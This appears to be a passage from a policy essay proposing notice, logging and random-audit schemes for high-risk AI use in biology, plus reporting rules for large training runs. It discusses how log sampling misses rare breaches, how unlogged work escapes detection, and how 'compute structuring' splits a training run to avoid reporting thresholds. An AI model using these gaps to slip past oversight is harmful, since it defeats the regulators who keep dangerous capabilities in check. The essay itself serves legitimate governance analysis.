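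The laboratory's project might involve eight named researchers testing three vaccines against variants of one virus for six months. Its notice would cover any number of sessions within those limits, much as an American chip exporter's notice covers later shipments up to a stated quantity. The laboratory would need to file a second notice to work on another virus or to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the laboratory's own data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests restricting access to fine-tuning because it can add risky abilities without oversight.

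### What the laboratory sends

The laboratory files its notice and waits 14 days before it starts, and the regulator can object during that time. In an outbreak, the laboratory may start at once, but it must file within 24 hours, and the regulator must then confirm that the emergency was real. Without that confirmation, the laboratory could declare an emergency whenever the wait was inconvenient, as American presidents have done with arms sales.

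In the notice, the laboratory gives its reasons for the project in its own words, because the surveillance court learned very little from the FBI's menu of ready-made reasons. The laboratory also lists the scientist in charge, the model version, the virus and the end date, and explains why the public version of the model is inadequate.

Somebody has to check this. Carter and Butchello suggest looking at grant documents and contacting another person at the institution who knows the project. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, would have the scientist apply through a research institution, which confirms the scientist's identity and vouches for the purpose. The model comes from banking, where rules against money laundering require banks to know their customers and watch for unusual transactions. A declared purpose makes odd behaviour easier to recognise. A reviewer would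 find it normal for an influenza vaccine researcher to generate sequences that resemble viral proteins, but the same sequences would need explaining if they came from someone who claims to study mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy.

Vouching favours scientists at rich, established institutions. Several experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria so that the checks would not shut out legitimate researchers elsewhere, particularly in poorer countries. Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an outsider and take responsibility for that person's conduct, though this helps a visiting scholar more than a new laboratory that no institution knows.

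Some of these elements already exist in private contracts. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which resembles the company's cybersecurity contract, requires customers to report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours, but does not require either side to tell a regulator.

### Who reads the notice and what they can do

The laboratory sends its notice to a government regulator and to the company that supplies the model. The company separately tells the regulator when it opens the laboratory's access, so the regulator can compare the two reports. Both sides of a nerve-agent transfer have to declare it for the same reason. If the company reports access for which the regulator has received no notice, the regulator knows whom to contact.

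The regulator also needs the power to act, because a finding alone, like the Czech one on the Prague airport cameras, does not oblige anyone to stop. In this scheme, it can object before the project starts and later order the company to suspend access. The laboratory can appeal. The rules should also promise lighter treatment for laboratories that promptly report honest errors, or many will not report them.

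It helps to decide in advance what will lead to a suspension. Panjabi (2026) argues in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* that AI biosecurity needs clear triggers for action as well as voluntary safeguards. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, similarly asks developers to link each level of capability to a named response. It also finds that risk evaluations have focused on the ordinary version of a model and covered trusted access less consistently. This gap is serious because the laboratory's version has fewer safeguards. The regulator should see test results for the version the laboratory will use.

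A suspended user may move to another supplier. Feldman and colleagues propose that companies share a list of people and institutions that have lost access, and that a human reviews each case before a company suspends anyone. A shared list makes it harder for suspended users to get access elsewhere, but it also spreads one company's mistakes to others, so the right of appeal has to cover the list too.

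### Checking 50 sessions in 1,000

The company's system logs each session automatically, and the laboratory cannot edit the log. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), logging is "only as useful as the processes that examine it", so someone has to read part of the log.

Suppose the researchers open 1,000 sessions in six months and 20 of them, or 2%, break the terms. The regulator picks 50 sessions at random. The first of the 20 bad sessions has a 950 in 1,000 chance of falling outside the sample. If it does, the second has a 949 in 999 chance, and so on down to the twentieth. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

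1 − (950/1000 × 949/999 × … × 931/981) ≈ 0.645

Checking 150 sessions instead raises the chance from about 64% to about 96%.

| Bad sessions among 1,000 | Check 50 | Check 150 | Check 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64.5% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 23% | 56% | 83% |
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 30% |

These figures hold only if the reader recognises every bad session. A reader who recognises only 70% of them has about a 51% chance of finding at least one of the 20 in 50 checks. New York's police supervisors caught far less than 70% of unlawful stops, so the regulator should occasionally have a second expert read the same sessions.

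A random sample can show whether breaches are common, but it is likely to miss a single dangerous one. Automatic flags can help catch such a breach by sending unusual sessions straight to a reader. The regulator still needs the random sample, because flags find only what their designers expected. Neither method finds work that was never logged. To detect that, the regulator needs to compare the log with another record, such as the laboratory's own project files.

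The regulator draws the sample, since a laboratory that chose its own sessions would choose ones that showed no problems. The company must also keep the log until the regulator has sampled it. Under Anthropic's default retention period of 30 days, most of the sessions would be deleted before a check at the end of the project, so the regulator would have to sample every month or require longer storage.

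### The yearly figure and the renewal

Suppose the regulator checks 150 sessions and finds three that broke the terms. In two, a visiting student used a colleague's login. In the third, a researcher asked about a virus that was not in the notice. If that rate held across all sessions, about 20 would have broken the terms, although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 55.

The public learns of this through a yearly report, which lists the laboratory's project under vaccine research, as one of perhaps 130, without naming the laboratory. The report also gives the number of projects the regulator stopped or suspended, the number of sessions it checked and the breaches it found. It counts late notices separately, because late reports have created false trends in American wiretap figures. If only one laboratory works on a type of project, the regulator merges that type with another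 so that readers cannot identify the laboratory.

The permission lapses after six months. The laboratory wants another six, so it has to show what it has achieved and why it still needs the exception, much as growers had to do each year for methyl bromide. It has finished its work on one vaccine, and the newest public model can now answer its questions about a second. The regulator renews the project for the third vaccine only, on condition that every researcher has a separate login. If any of the laboratory's notices had been outstanding, the regulator would have waited for them before deciding.

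The restriction may also need an end date. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that under most proposals to limit AI development, the agreement would eventually end, because broad limits would give up some of the technology's benefits. If a restriction continues after public models have caught up, users have to file notices about abilities that are available to anyone.

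### Training runs and a company's own models

Most published proposals concern how powerful models are made rather than how they are used. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and leave those below 10²² alone. Sixteen of the chips that were standard in 2025, which together cost about $500,000, would reach the lower limit in about a week.

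A developer that wants to train a model between those limits must first report its code, data and estimated number of calculations to an international technical body. This report is an application for prior authorisation, because American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing before it starts. The technical body can also allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine or safety testing, but either country can veto the exception. Owners of AI chips must give 14 days' notice before moving them and wait for approval.

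The draft similarly divides restricted research into prohibited research and "controlled" research, which a country may permit if it monitors the work and opens it to the technical body. Controlled research comes closest to a permitted exception with a notification duty. The boundary between the two categories would cause disputes, because the same technical body draws it and can move it as the science changes.

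Under this treaty, the laboratory could use an existing model without reporting why. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that such a regime can allow this as long as existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. Once they are, governments would have to monitor their use too, even on small groups of chips. A treaty that came too late to prevent such models would therefore also need something like the laboratory's scheme.

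*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a milder rule. Companies would notify their own government before any training run above 10²⁶ calculations, which is 100 times the level at which the draft treaty bans training altogether. Only a few companies train such models, once or twice a year, so officials would have time to read every notice.

A developer could try to stay below any of these limits by splitting one training run across several cloud providers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this "compute structuring" and warns that it will be hard to detect unless the providers share information. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends that owners also register large groups of chips, with size measured by speed or memory. The register would be a second record, made by people who may have no reason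 to hide the run.

The United States had a reporting duty of this kind under an executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report large training runs and cloud providers to report large clusters. Another order revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes the episode as evidence that governments can run such a system, but notes that nobody had an independent way to check whether the reports were accurate or complete.

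Other proposals cover the models that companies use internally, sometimes before the public has them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests giving selected government bodies a description of a new system before the company's staff begin using it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use changes significantly. The report would include, for example, the share of changes to the company's training systems that a human expert reviews. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted outsiders would get the details.

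| Proposal | What triggers a report | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations | Before it starts, with written approval | International technical body |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | A training run above 10²⁶ calculations | Before it starts | National government |
| *AI Behind Closed Doors* | Internal use of a new system | Before staff use it | Staff with access and selected government bodies |
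| Charnock and colleagues | A significant change in internal use | At the change, or every 90 days if sooner | Public, regulators and trusted outsiders |
| Carter and Butchello | A request for a risky biological tool | Before access | Developer or hosting platform |
| Feldman and colleagues | A researcher's request for access | Before access, with monitoring afterwards | Research institution, then the tool's host |

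Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify a company's report. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a false statement stays on the record and may be exposed later. But they acknowledge that a company may examine its own practices less closely if it must disclose what it finds, which may be the greater danger. Direct inspection reduces both problems. The evaluation group METR has since studied the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' permission.

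### Secrets, volume and speed

A register of laboratories that work on dangerous viruses would interest a terrorist or a foreign spy. The notice can describe the purpose and the type of virus without giving methods or results, and the logs can stay on the company's servers, where cleared inspectors read them. The draft treaty protects secret training data similarly, by barring inspectors from removing any data from the site. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes protected computing environments in which approved scientists work with hazardous data but can take out only statistics or harmless summaries. Inspectors could work under the same rule. Officials could still leak information and hackers could still break in, so the regulator should collect no more detail than it will use.

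The regulator could also receive more notices than it can read. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends reporting a capability well before it becomes unacceptably dangerous, which gives earlier warning but produces more reports. Sampling deals with much of this problem, because the chance of catching a violation depends far more on the number of sessions checked than on the share. If 2% of a million sessions broke the terms, 150 random checks would find at least one violation about 95% of the time. The work of reading notices is harder to reduce if hundreds of thousands of organisations want exceptions, as Anthropic expects for cybersecurity. The regulator would then have to let low-risk projects start without review and apply its waiting period only to the rest.

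The scheme can work for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, even though an agent can send thousands of requests before an official opens one notice. The waiting period comes before the project, and the agent can then work at full speed within the approved limits. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends giving agents in biology only the permissions they need and requiring human authorisation before any safety-critical action. The laboratory's agent could compare thousands of vaccine designs overnight but would need a named researcher's approval to order DNA or start a laboratory robot.

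This reply is weaker in cybersecurity, where an agent can do the damage without waiting for laboratory work. A security tester's notice can list the computers the agent may attack, but the list protects other computers only if the company's software blocks the agent from reaching them.

### Government users

Governments may want the exceptions more than anyone else, yet be the least willing to accept the duties that come with them. According to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI already gives some American and allied agencies access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences. The laboratories using it include Lawrence Livermore, which designs nuclear weapons. The draft treaty allows less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites, and Scher and colleagues concede that other countries might find this unfair.

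Secret projects can still be reported, but the notice needs a different recipient. A military laboratory could notify a cleared inspector or a secret court like the one that oversees the FBI's searches, and the yearly public report could include the number of secret projects.

This works best when the model runs on the company's servers, because the company's log is then a record the agency doesn't control. If the agency runs its own copy, it writes both the notice and the log. The law could require that an inspector from outside the agency have permanent access to the log before the agency receives its copy. A government determined to escape oversight could still change the law or ignore the inspector, and a notification duty cannot prevent that.

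### When notice comes too late

A single misuse could start an epidemic. If one session in 1,000 is dangerous, a regulator who checks 150 of them will miss it 85% of the time, and may read it too late even when the sample includes it. A good log would not stop the disease, though it would help investigators find the person responsible.

For this reason, the laboratory's permission should never cover some requests. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives vetted institutions more detailed answers but still blocks help with weapons. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biology questions models refuse, recommends that developers remove the most dangerous category of content from training data and have models refuse it to everyone except researchers checking that the removal worked. A second category would be open to verified scientists whose institutions oversee them, with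 tighter limits for the most dangerous pathogens. *BioTIER* notes that nobody has yet systematically deployed the user checks this requires.

A full ban is the better tool when a request has almost no legitimate purpose, or when a single failure would be irreversible and nobody can check the use in time. However, a ban may leave a laboratory unprepared for a threat it was not allowed to study. In cybersecurity, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) includes denial by default among its options, alongside managed access and actively promoting tools for defenders.

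Prior authorisation suits uses that are dangerous but few enough for someone to examine each one, such as the largest training runs and requests to download a restricted model. Once a model is downloaded, the developer can no longer log its use or withdraw it. The laboratory should therefore need the regulator's explicit approval to get its own copy, even if the regulator hasn't replied after 14 days. Notice with a waiting period makes more sense for the laboratory's sessions on the company's servers, where the company and the regulator can still stop the work.

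A draft US Senate bill would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, September 2026). This power could stop the worst releases, but it would be a clumsy way to deal with one customer who misuses a model that others use safely.

None of these measures controls a model that people have already downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which 23% of the best biological AI tools had high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, which is about one in seven of the best tools. In another study, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. A laboratory that wanted to avoid the notices, or a terrorist, could use one of these tools instead. Governments would then have to rely on later checks. For example, companies that make DNA to order often ask for a biosafety officer's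 signature when an order resembles part of a pathogen, whichever software designed it.
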